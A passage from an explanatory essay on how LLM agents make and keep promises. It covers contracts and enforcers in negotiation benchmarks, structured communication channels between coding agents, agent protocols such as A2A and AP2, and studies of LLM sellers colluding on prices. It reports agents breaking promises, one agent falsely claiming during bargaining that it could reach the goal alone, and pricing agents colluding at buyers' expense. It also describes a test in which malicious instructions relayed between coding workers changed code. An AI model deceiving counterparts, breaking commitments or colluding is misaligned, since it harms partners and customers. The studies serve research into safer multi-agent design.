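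Matches between different models show the effect of enforcement more directly. On boards where each agent needed the other's help, Qwen3-30B moved first against GPT-4.1 and kept only 6 of its 102 promises, while GPT-4.1 kept 34 of 43. Qwen averaged 51.5 points and GPT-4.1 only 3.2. The binding contract raised these averages to 65.2 and 48.5, so even the agent that had been breaking its promises did better.

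### Code, natural language and points

Wyse and colleagues compared three forms of contract. The agents negotiated each one before the first move, in at most eight messages.

In the first form, a judge model turns the agreement into code that lists squares and which agent supplies the chips for each. Both agents must confirm this list. The software then transfers the chips automatically, and an agent that no longer has the chips it owes scores zero. In the second form, the agreement stays in natural language, and at every move the judge reads the whole negotiation and decides whether the agreement covers that move. The third form transfers points instead of chips. An agent can promise its partner up to 20 of its points if it reaches the goal, and the software deducts them at the end.

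| Contract | Both finished | Joint score, as share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 77% |
| Code for moves | 79% | 89% |
| Natural language | 57% | 75% |
| Points | 62% | 78% |

These averages cover 20 boards on which both agents can finish alone, 20 mutually dependent boards on which neither can, and 40 asymmetric boards on which only Red can. On the mutually dependent boards, both agents finished in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with a code contract and 46% with a natural-language contract.

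The natural-language contracts covered about as many squares as the coded ones, roughly 2.6 per game. But the two agents needed four chips from each other on these boards, so they had to make further deals. Agents with a coded contract proposed 3.0 such deals per game, while those with a natural-language contract proposed 1.4. Agents with a natural-language contract cited it in 94% of their refusals to trade, compared with 74% for agents with a coded contract. They seem to have treated the contract as if it covered every trade they needed.

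Contracts for moves made less difference when agents could swap chips immediately. In that version, both agents finished in 65% of games without a contract and 71% with a code contract. This makes sense, because an immediate swap leaves neither agent time to break a promise.

### Who gains from a contract

On asymmetric boards, coded contracts raised the weaker agent's average score by 68% and made no significant difference to the stronger agent's. The scoring helps explain this, since an agent loses 5 points when it covers one of its partner's squares and saves 5 when its partner covers one of its own. If Red, the stronger agent, trades one square for one, its score doesn't change, but Blue reaches the goal. In 49% of coded contracts on asymmetric boards, both agents covered the same number of squares, even though Red could have asked for more.

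When the agents negotiated over points, the stronger agent bargained harder. In 39% of the points contracts on asymmetric boards, only one agent was to receive anything. In one game between two copies of GPT-4.1, Red opened by demanding 20 points for its help, Blue offered 5, and they settled on 18. The form of a contract can therefore affect how agents divide the gains, perhaps because a number of points is easier to compare than a set of squares and routes.

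On asymmetric boards, few games ended with both agents beating the best score they could have achieved alone. None did without a contract, compared with 6% with coded contracts, 9% with natural-language contracts and 10% with points contracts.

Most of these figures come from one run per board. Repeating GPT-4.1's games five times didn't change the ranking of the contracts for that model. Both CoopEval and CT-Bench used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may negotiate better contracts or find more ways around them.

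### Incomplete terms and mistaken judges

No contract can list everything that might happen. The agents in CT-Bench left gaps in their contracts even on a board with 16 squares and no hidden information. Programming tasks are much harder to cover. The two CooperBench agents that disagreed about a default setting could have signed a binding contract about line numbers and still produced a program that failed.

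Natural language can cover more cases in fewer words, but someone has to interpret it. Wyse and colleagues found only 3 errors in 1,155 moves that the judge had approved as part of an agreement. That is a good record, but a check of approved moves can't show how often the judge refused moves that the agreement covered. The agents also weren't told to look for loopholes, which agents with more at stake might do.

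Having both sides confirm a coded summary before the contract takes effect is a reasonable safeguard because it exposes many misunderstandings before anyone relies on them. Programming agents could similarly agree on a test that the merged program must pass. The test would catch a wrong default only if one of the agents had thought to check for it.

Enforcement also doesn't cover the claims agents make while bargaining. In a published negotiation on a mutually dependent board, Blue falsely said that it could reach the goal without trading, and Red accepted this and improved its offer. The software would still have enforced the resulting contract.

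### Unequal bargaining power

A binding contract can lock an agent into a bad deal, even if the agent was free to refuse it. In CoopEval's public goods game with contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 0.85 points on average, less than the 1 point everyone gets if all defect, while Qwen3-30B earned 1.78. Claude's figure is very uncertain, but Tewolde and colleagues also describe Claude as sometimes overly nice under contracts.

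An unequal deal can still be better than none. Reaching the goal is worth at least 20 points, so Blue gains at least 2 after paying Red 18, whereas it would get nothing if it stayed stuck. Rules can also limit how much the stronger side takes. CT-Bench capped payments at 20 points. Hiding each agent's position and chips from the other during negotiation also reduced Red's average net gain from points contracts on asymmetric boards from 12.9 to 5.1, but agents without this information may miss deals that would help both.

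### Threats and collusion

The devices that make promises credible also make threats credible. Suppose one player in the Prisoner's Dilemma submits a program that defects 40% of the time if the other player's program always cooperates, and always defects otherwise. The other player gets $0.6 \times 2 = 1.2$ points on average by always cooperating, and at most 1 by submitting anything else. A player that cares only about points therefore cooperates, and the one making the threat gets 2.4 on average. Tennenholtz's theorem covers this outcome as well as equal cooperation.

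Threats can also leave everyone worse off. In the Snowdrift game described earlier, a driver who makes a binding commitment to stay in the car forces the other to shovel, which gives the first driver 5 points and the other 1. If both commit at the same time, they stay stuck and get nothing.

Requiring everyone's consent makes a contract harder to use as a threat, because no agent can impose it on the others. But an agent could still bind itself beforehand to reject every offer except its own. On asymmetric boards in CT-Bench, take-it-or-leave-it offers were associated with an average net gain of 7.4 points for Red, even though Red was not bound by them. An enforcer could refuse to recognise commitments that an agent made alone before bargaining began. That would block some harmless commitments too, but it seems a sensible default where agents bargain with strangers.

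The parties' consent to a contract doesn't protect people outside it. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers cooperate by keeping their prices high, which is good for them and bad for their customers. Tewolde and colleagues warn about this kind of collusion. An enforcer should therefore also consider who else a contract affects.

### Who enforces the commitment

In both benchmarks, the software running the game enforced the contracts. It held all the points and chips, saw every action and had no interests of its own. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) discusses why enforcement is harder outside a game. Courts are costly, and contracts often don't cover the case that comes up. Mediators may use their position for their own benefit. A program can also change after the other side has inspected it.

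Secure hardware can address the last problem. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that runs a program in isolation and gives outsiders cryptographic proof of which program it is running. Two agents could run a mediator there and check that it follows the agreed plan. Schlegel and Sun note that attackers have found ways to extract information from such hardware, for example by timing its operations. The proof also doesn't show whether the program's terms are fair.

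*Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* mentions smart contracts as another possibility. These are programs run by a network of computers so that no single party can change the result. Both agents could pay a deposit into a smart contract, which would release the money according to the terms. This may be enough if the commitment is to make a payment. But if an agent promises to write good tests, the contract can't determine whether the tests are good. Someone has to inspect them and report the result, and both agents have to trust that report.

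For many agents, the company that operates them may be the most practical enforcer. It can read the logs, block a tool call that breaks an agreement, and compensate the other side. This works well when the same company runs both agents. If different companies run them, each has a reason to side with its own agent, and an outside enforcer is worth paying for only if it costs less than the two sides gain by cooperating. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation raises each player's payoff from 1 to 2, so enforcement is worth at most 1 point to each player.

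## How to design the communication channel

Contracts and mediators change what an agent gains by keeping its word. A developer can also change the channel, the arrangement that fixes who can send what to whom, when, in what form and with what record. This is often easier, because the channel is ordinary software in the harness. Six choices matter most for promises:

| Choice | What it can change |
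|---|---|
| Simultaneous or sequential messages | Whether a speaker can adapt its announcement to the others' |
| Public or private messages | Whether a speaker can tell different agents different things |
| One message or many | Whether agents can correct an announcement, and how long they spend talking |
| Remembered or discarded | Whether the promise is still in the prompt when the action is due |
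| Free text or typed fields | Whether software can read the promise |
| Checked against later action or not | Whether the receiver learns of a broken promise in time |

### Order, audience, number and memory

Speaking in turn can help agents coordinate. If two people who want to meet each name the station or the café at random and at the same time, they name different places half the time. If one speaks first, the other can agree. Taking turns helps less if later speakers don't use what they have heard. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, Shi and colleagues' Llama agents spoke in turn, but nearly all offered to volunteer and then backed out.

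Speaking last can also help an agent exploit the others, as GPT-5.2 seems to have done among Llama agents. But none of the game experiments described earlier directly compared simultaneous and sequential messages. Lorè and colleagues always used simultaneous messages, Shi and colleagues always used sequential ones, and the two groups tested different models on mostly different games.

Private messages let a speaker make incompatible promises to different listeners, as Cicero did when it dealt separately with Germany and England. A public announcement makes this harder and gives every listener the same evidence about the speaker's reliability, but it also adds text to the prompts of agents that don't need it. The experiments above used either public or private messages without comparing them, so it is unknown how much the choice affects how often agents break promises.

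A second round of messages would let an agent withdraw an offer after hearing that another agent has volunteered. But each extra message takes time, and in COOP² the GPT-5.4 teams that talked completed fewer game steps than silent teams. COOP² and CooperBench both compared talking with silence, and neither tested one message against several under otherwise equal conditions.

There is better evidence for giving the channel a memory. In the office-chat experiment, a ledger helped most models keep track of cancellations, but it also preserved unauthorised ones. A channel that records promises therefore needs a rule about who may change the record.

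### Artefacts instead of messages

*AECP* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a channel that changes both the form of messages and whether software checks them. A leader agent reads a program's specification, divides the program into modules and assigns them to three workers. The workers write code in a shared workspace and communicate only through artefacts, which are structured records that the harness stores and acts on.

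One kind of artefact holds findings. For example, a worker may record that a function returns nothing when a user doesn't exist, along with the relevant code location and an optional short test. If the test contradicts the finding, the harness rejects it. Otherwise, the harness stores the finding and adds it to another worker's prompt when that worker opens the relevant code. The finding is still free text, but the second worker no longer has to remember it from an earlier message.

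The other kind holds commitments about how modules fit together. A commitment works as follows:

1. A worker declares the functions and classes that its module will provide, including their inputs and what they return.
2. The harness creates stubs, placeholders with the declared names and inputs. Other workers can write code that refers to them before the real functions exist.
3. Workers that depend on a function register this with the harness.
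4. When the first worker submits its module, a checker compares the code with the latest declaration.
5. If the code provably contradicts the declaration, the harness rejects it and reports the mismatch. The worker must then correct the code or revise the declaration.
6. If the declaration changes, the harness notifies the registered workers whose functions it affects. They can't finish until they have read the new version and registered again.

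The checker reads the code without running it. For each property, it records a pass, a failure or an abstention, and it rejects the submission if any property fails. For example, a submission fails if the worker declared that a class has an `errors` attribute but the code only creates `_problems`. In runs with Claude Opus 4.6 on 104 tasks, the harness rejected 16% of submissions. This figure is roughly comparable to a break rate, except that the worker can still repair the code.

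The check could have caught the missing `max_batch_size` setting in CooperBench if the worker had declared it as an input. But it doesn't compare default values, so it would have missed the disagreement over whether "CA" and "ca" count as different cities. Passing means only that the checker found no contradiction, so the function may still do the wrong thing.

A worker can also revise its declaration to match its faulty code. The workers that depend on it are warned but can't veto the change. In a commitment's life cycle, this means the debtor can change what it owes as long as it tells the creditor. The commitment is weak, but it prevents a change from going unnoticed.

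### What changed in success and cost

Xue and colleagues compared AECP with three other arrangements on three sets of tasks, using five models. The first was a single agent. The second was a team with the same leader, plan and shared workspace as AECP, but with free-form messages. In the third, workers used separate copies of the program, which a manager merged.

Across the 15 combinations of model and task set, the average share of hidden tests passed was 52.1% with AECP and 47.1% with a single agent. The reported gains imply about 41% for the team with free-form messages and 48% for the team with a manager. AECP was also faster than these two teams, by 16.5% and 24.9%. The results for Claude Opus 4.8 on the 104-task set show the trade-offs:

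| Arrangement | Tests passed | Average time | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 65% | 868 seconds | 7.5 million |
| Team with free-form messages | 51% | 1,194 seconds | 6.9 million |
| Team with a manager | 66% | 1,753 seconds | 10.5 million |
| AECP | 68% | 775 seconds | 10.1 million |

(A token is a short piece of text, and providers usually charge by the token.)

For this model, AECP mainly recovered the performance lost through teamwork. It beat a single agent by only 3 percentage points, which is no larger than the variation between runs. It used about a third more tokens but finished 11% sooner. Claude Sonnet 5 gained more on another task set, passing 66% of tests with AECP and 55% as a single agent.

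The advantage over free-form messages is much larger, but the experiment doesn't show which feature of AECP produced it. AECP changed the form of messages, when agents received them and whether the harness checked the code, all at the same time. The researchers did add the features in two steps, starting from the team with a manager, but reported only token use. Sharing the workspace and the findings cut tokens by 25.5%, and adding the contracts cut the remainder by another 13.2%. Free-form promises with the same check might work nearly as well.

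An analysis of the free-form teams suggests why both features could help. Workers running on Opus 4.6 used 26.8% of their tokens to find out things a teammate already knew, and another 22.2% to rewrite code because their modules didn't fit together. These figures rely on labels assigned by a language model. The researchers checked 50 of the cases it flagged and confirmed them all, but this check can't establish how many cases the model missed.

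Even with AECP, workers used only 36% of the findings delivered to them, as judged by a language model. Tasks averaged about 42 deliveries each. Findings that had passed their test made up 71% of those delivered and 88% of those used. Workers may have relied on them because of the test, or findings that are easy to test may be more useful.

Restricting the form of messages also blocked one kind of attack. In 20 cases, the researchers gave one worker malicious instructions and told it to pass them on. With free-form messages, the instructions reached another worker in 19 cases and changed its code in 8. With AECP, they never reached another worker, because the attack relied on a message tool that AECP removes. The experiment did not test attacks that hide instructions in an artefact or in the shared code.

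### Deciding what is worth sending

A channel can also filter messages by how confident the sender is. *CommCP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two simulated robots exploring a home. Each had three questions to answer, such as where a cushion was, and could tell the other what it had seen. A small language model judged whether each object was likely to help the partner, and the channel sent only judgements whose probability exceeded a threshold.

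The researchers used conformal prediction to set the threshold from labelled examples in 20 other homes. This method normally guarantees that the correct answer passes with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Here the thresholds were at the 0.6 and 0.82 quantiles, so only about 40% and 18% of the example scores would exceed them. The claimed guarantee therefore looks doubtful, and it is safer to treat the method as a calibrated threshold that favours the most confident messages.

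The filter was still useful, and in this task what the robots sent mattered more than how fast they could send it. Without the filter, robots that exchanged messages did about as well as those that used the same exploration method without messages. With it, they finished in 445 seconds on average, compared with 594 for a simpler method without messages. Sending the same number of objects but choosing them at random didn't help. Varying the rate from one message every four seconds to four per second changed early progress but hardly affected the final success rate.

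These messages were observations, but a similar filter could work for promises. The harness could estimate a speaker's reliability from its record of keeping promises and attach the estimate to the message, so each listener could set a threshold based on its own stakes. Asking the speaker how committed it is would be less useful, since every agent in Kang and colleagues' experiment said it was strongly committed, including those that later broke the rules.

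Developers can also have a language model design the messages. Bae, Park and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, did this for small neural networks that learn by trial and error to play games as a team. The language model, GPT-4.1 in most experiments, read a description of the game and wrote a program that turns each player's observations into messages. The players then trained with this program and needed no language model during play.

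To improve the first draft, the researchers trained another network to reconstruct the state of the game from what each player saw and received. They told GPT-4.1 which facts the players couldn't reconstruct, and it added messages about those facts. They then did the same for facts that only some players could reconstruct.

In one StarCraft II task, only a scout could see the enemy, and ten teammates had to attack it together. The first version of the program sent the enemy's position relative to the scout, which was little use to a teammate that didn't know where the scout was. The second version added information about the scout's position. The third added a fixed reference point and the identities of the teammates that each player could see. The average win rate across the StarCraft tasks that depend on communication rose from 68.5% with the first version to 77.8% with the second and 82.9%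 with the third. These figures use the best of five settings for the required reconstruction accuracy, and the other four gave final win rates of 77.2% to 80.5%.

The players shared a goal and exchanged facts, so the experiment provides little evidence about promises. But its method of testing messages by what a receiver can infer from them would also work for promises. A developer could test whether an announcement lets the receiver predict the sender's next action and, if it doesn't, add the missing field. The developer would still need a separate test of responsiveness to show that the receiver uses the prediction.

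### What the standards record

Agents from different developers need a shared message format, and this problem is older than language models. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) standardised a language in which every message has a type, such as inform, request or propose. FIPA defined these types by the sender's beliefs and intentions. Roughly, an agent that sends an inform message should believe the content and intend the receiver to believe it too.

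The objection is that a receiver can't inspect the sender's beliefs, so it can't tell whether the sender is following the standard. The alternative, which Singh helped develop, defines messages by the public commitments they create. *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (2025) gives the example of a sale, in which the seller's offer creates a conditional commitment. When the buyer accepts, the buyer becomes committed to paying and the seller to supplying the goods. An observer can check whether they keep these commitments by looking at the messages and what happens afterwards.

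The objection applies to language models too. A harness can record a model's written plan, but that plan can be an incomplete or inaccurate account of what leads to the action. It is much easier to check whether the promised function exists.

Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google published in April 2025, is a current standard for delegating work between agents. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reports that A2A's developers froze version 1.0 in March 2026 and that the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation in August. A2A treats the other agent as opaque, so a client sees the agent's description of itself and the state of each task, but not the agent's model, memory or plan.

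The task states in Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for the A2A standard, match some stages of a commitment. In the comparison below, the client that delegates the task is the creditor and the agent that does it is the debtor.

| Stage of a commitment | Closest A2A task state |
|---|---|
| Created, still conditional | No separate state |
| In force | Submitted or working |
| Discharged | Completed |
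| Released by the creditor | Canceled, if the client requested it |
| Cancelled by the debtor | Rejected, if the agent decides not to continue |
| Violated | None |

The match is loose. The agent doing the work reports "completed", and A2A doesn't require anyone to check the result. A2A also has no dedicated field for a promise, its condition, its deadline or its creditor. An agent could write "I will update the tests by noon" in a message, but A2A handles that sentence like any other text and does nothing at noon if the tests are unchanged.

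Developers can add such fields, since A2A allows custom metadata and extensions, but both sides would then have to agree on what the fields mean. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) argues that A2A's general weakness is that it standardises the envelope of a message but leaves the models to interpret the content. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) lists four official example extensions, including one for timestamps and one for traceability, and finds that none addresses governance.

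The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), available as an extension of A2A, records much more about purchases. In AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a user signs a mandate that states what a shopping agent may buy, such as a pair of headphones for at most $100. The agent finds an offer signed by the merchant, then signs a second mandate for that exact purchase. Ordinary code, rather than a language model, must verify that the purchase satisfies the user's limits. Signed receipts record whether the merchant and the payment processor accepted.

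A mandate permits the agent to buy the headphones, but the agent hasn't promised the merchant that it will. The signed offer and the signed purchase together come closer to the commitments in a sale, and they provide evidence if the two sides later disagree. But AP2 covers only payments, and version 0.2 doesn't cover how one shopping agent could delegate a mandate to another. Neither standard therefore has a general way to express a promise from one agent to another.

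### One promise between two coding agents

An extension for such promises could be fairly small. Suppose agent A will write a function that loads a table from a file, and agent B will write a report that uses the function. B needs the function to skip damaged rows unless the caller asks for strict checking. A shared clock counts both agents' steps.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Debtor | A |
| Creditor | B |
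| Action | Add `load_table(path, strict=False)` to `loader.py` |
| Condition | B accepts these terms |
| Deadline | Step 60 |
| Check | The function has these inputs, and it loads a file with one damaged row when the caller leaves out `strict` |

The promise could then go as follows:

1. **Step 10: promise.** A fills in the fields through a tool. The harness would refuse the promise if A couldn't edit `loader.py` or if A's run ended before step 60, since such a promise would be empty.
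2. **Step 12: acceptance.** B accepts, and the harness adds the open promise to both agents' prompts. It also creates a stub, so B can start on the report.
3. **Step 45: check.** A submits the function, but it stops with an error at the damaged row. The harness shows both agents the failed test and leaves the promise open.
4. **Step 48: release.** B has found that the project already contains a suitable loader, so it releases A. The harness accepts this because B is the creditor. It would have ignored a third agent's claim that nobody needs the function.
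5. **Step 49: notice.** The harness tells A to stop and removes the promise from its open list. The log keeps the promise, the failed test and the release.

If B had still needed the function, A could have fixed it and discharged the promise by passing the test. If A had not produced a working function by step 60, the harness would have marked the promise as violated and notified B, which could then have written the function itself.

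This design gives the creditor more control than AECP does. If A wants to change the function's inputs, the original promise stands until B agrees. That protects B's work, but it could delay A while B is busy. AECP lets A change the declaration and requires B to read the new version, which is probably better for small changes that B can easily adapt to.

The main drawback is extra tool calls, so agents should use the channel only for promises that others will rely on. Typed fields can also leave out details that free text would have included. Here, the test covers damaged rows but not other problems, such as an empty file. A free-text note next to the fields would let the agents mention such cases, but the harness couldn't check the note, and it could again carry malicious instructions.

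Researchers have mostly tested the parts of this design separately or in other settings, so its overall effect is unknown. A useful experiment would compare four versions, with free-text or typed promises and with or without a check. The comparison would show whether any benefit comes from the typed promises, the check or the combination, which can't be determined from the AECP results. In the free-text version with a check, a judge model could turn each promise into a test.

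### When a better channel harms others

So far, better communication has meant that agents keep their promises and coordinate more. This isn't always good for people outside the conversation, such as the customers of sellers that agree to keep prices high.

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) tested language-model sellers in a market where buyers and sellers both name prices. Over 30 rounds, sellers that could message one another tried to coordinate significantly more often. Their asking prices stayed above the competitive level on average and became more alike. Without messages, sellers did not keep prices above that level after the first 10 rounds.

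The sellers that talked nevertheless made less total profit over the 30 rounds, perhaps because their high asking prices reduced their sales. They became better at turning those prices into profit towards the end. A short trial that measured only the sellers' total profit could therefore make a harmful channel look harmless.

The market may also have made collusion unusually easy. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) appears to use the same market, with five buyers and five sellers. Each seller has only one lot to sell per round, so no seller gains by undercutting the others. A promise to hold prices high is therefore much easier to keep than a promise to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

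A pilot in *Sticky Collusion* suggests that closing the channel wouldn't always be enough to prevent collusion. Pairs of firms running on GPT-6 Luna set prices for 30 periods, each keeping notes from one period to the next. The market was adapted from earlier work by Fish and colleagues, in which pricing agents had colluded without a communication channel. The competitive price was $1.47, and the price that would maximise joint profit was $1.93. The researchers counted prices from $1.70, the midpoint, to 20% above $1.93 as collusion.

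Three of the five pairs reached this range, where buyers pay at least 16% more than the competitive price. The other two pairs charged more than the profit-maximising price. The three colluding pairs then stayed in the range for all 30 of their further periods combined. This fell to 9 of 30 periods when a fresh agent replaced one firm, and to 1 of 30 when fresh agents replaced both. Buyers didn't benefit, because the fresh agents started with even higher prices. Five markets are too few to estimate a reliable rate, but the result suggests that the end of collusion doesn't necessarily mean a return to competition.

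Limiting who can message whom makes it harder for sellers to collude directly. A marketplace can let sellers message buyers and delivery firms but not rival sellers. Prices in the double-auction study fell when sellers couldn't talk, which supports this limit. The limit is weaker if sellers can see one another's prices, because they can use prices as signals. Making sellers' messages public may not solve the problem either, because rivals can read them too.

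Logging the messages between sellers lets a marketplace operator see their promises and act on them. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) sets out an experiment in which each seller can stay silent or announce that it will be truthful, be deceptive, or sell at a loss to attract customers. The software records each announcement alongside the seller's later actions, so researchers can measure how often sellers break their word and how rivals respond. The same kind of log would help an operator find sellers that keep promises to one another at their customers' expense.

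Logging messages deters collusion only if someone reads the logs and can impose a penalty, and agents may learn to collude in harmless-looking wording. Logs also don't capture collusion that needs no messages. An operator should so compare prices with what competition would produce, and investigate sellers whose prices stay high even if their conversations look innocent.
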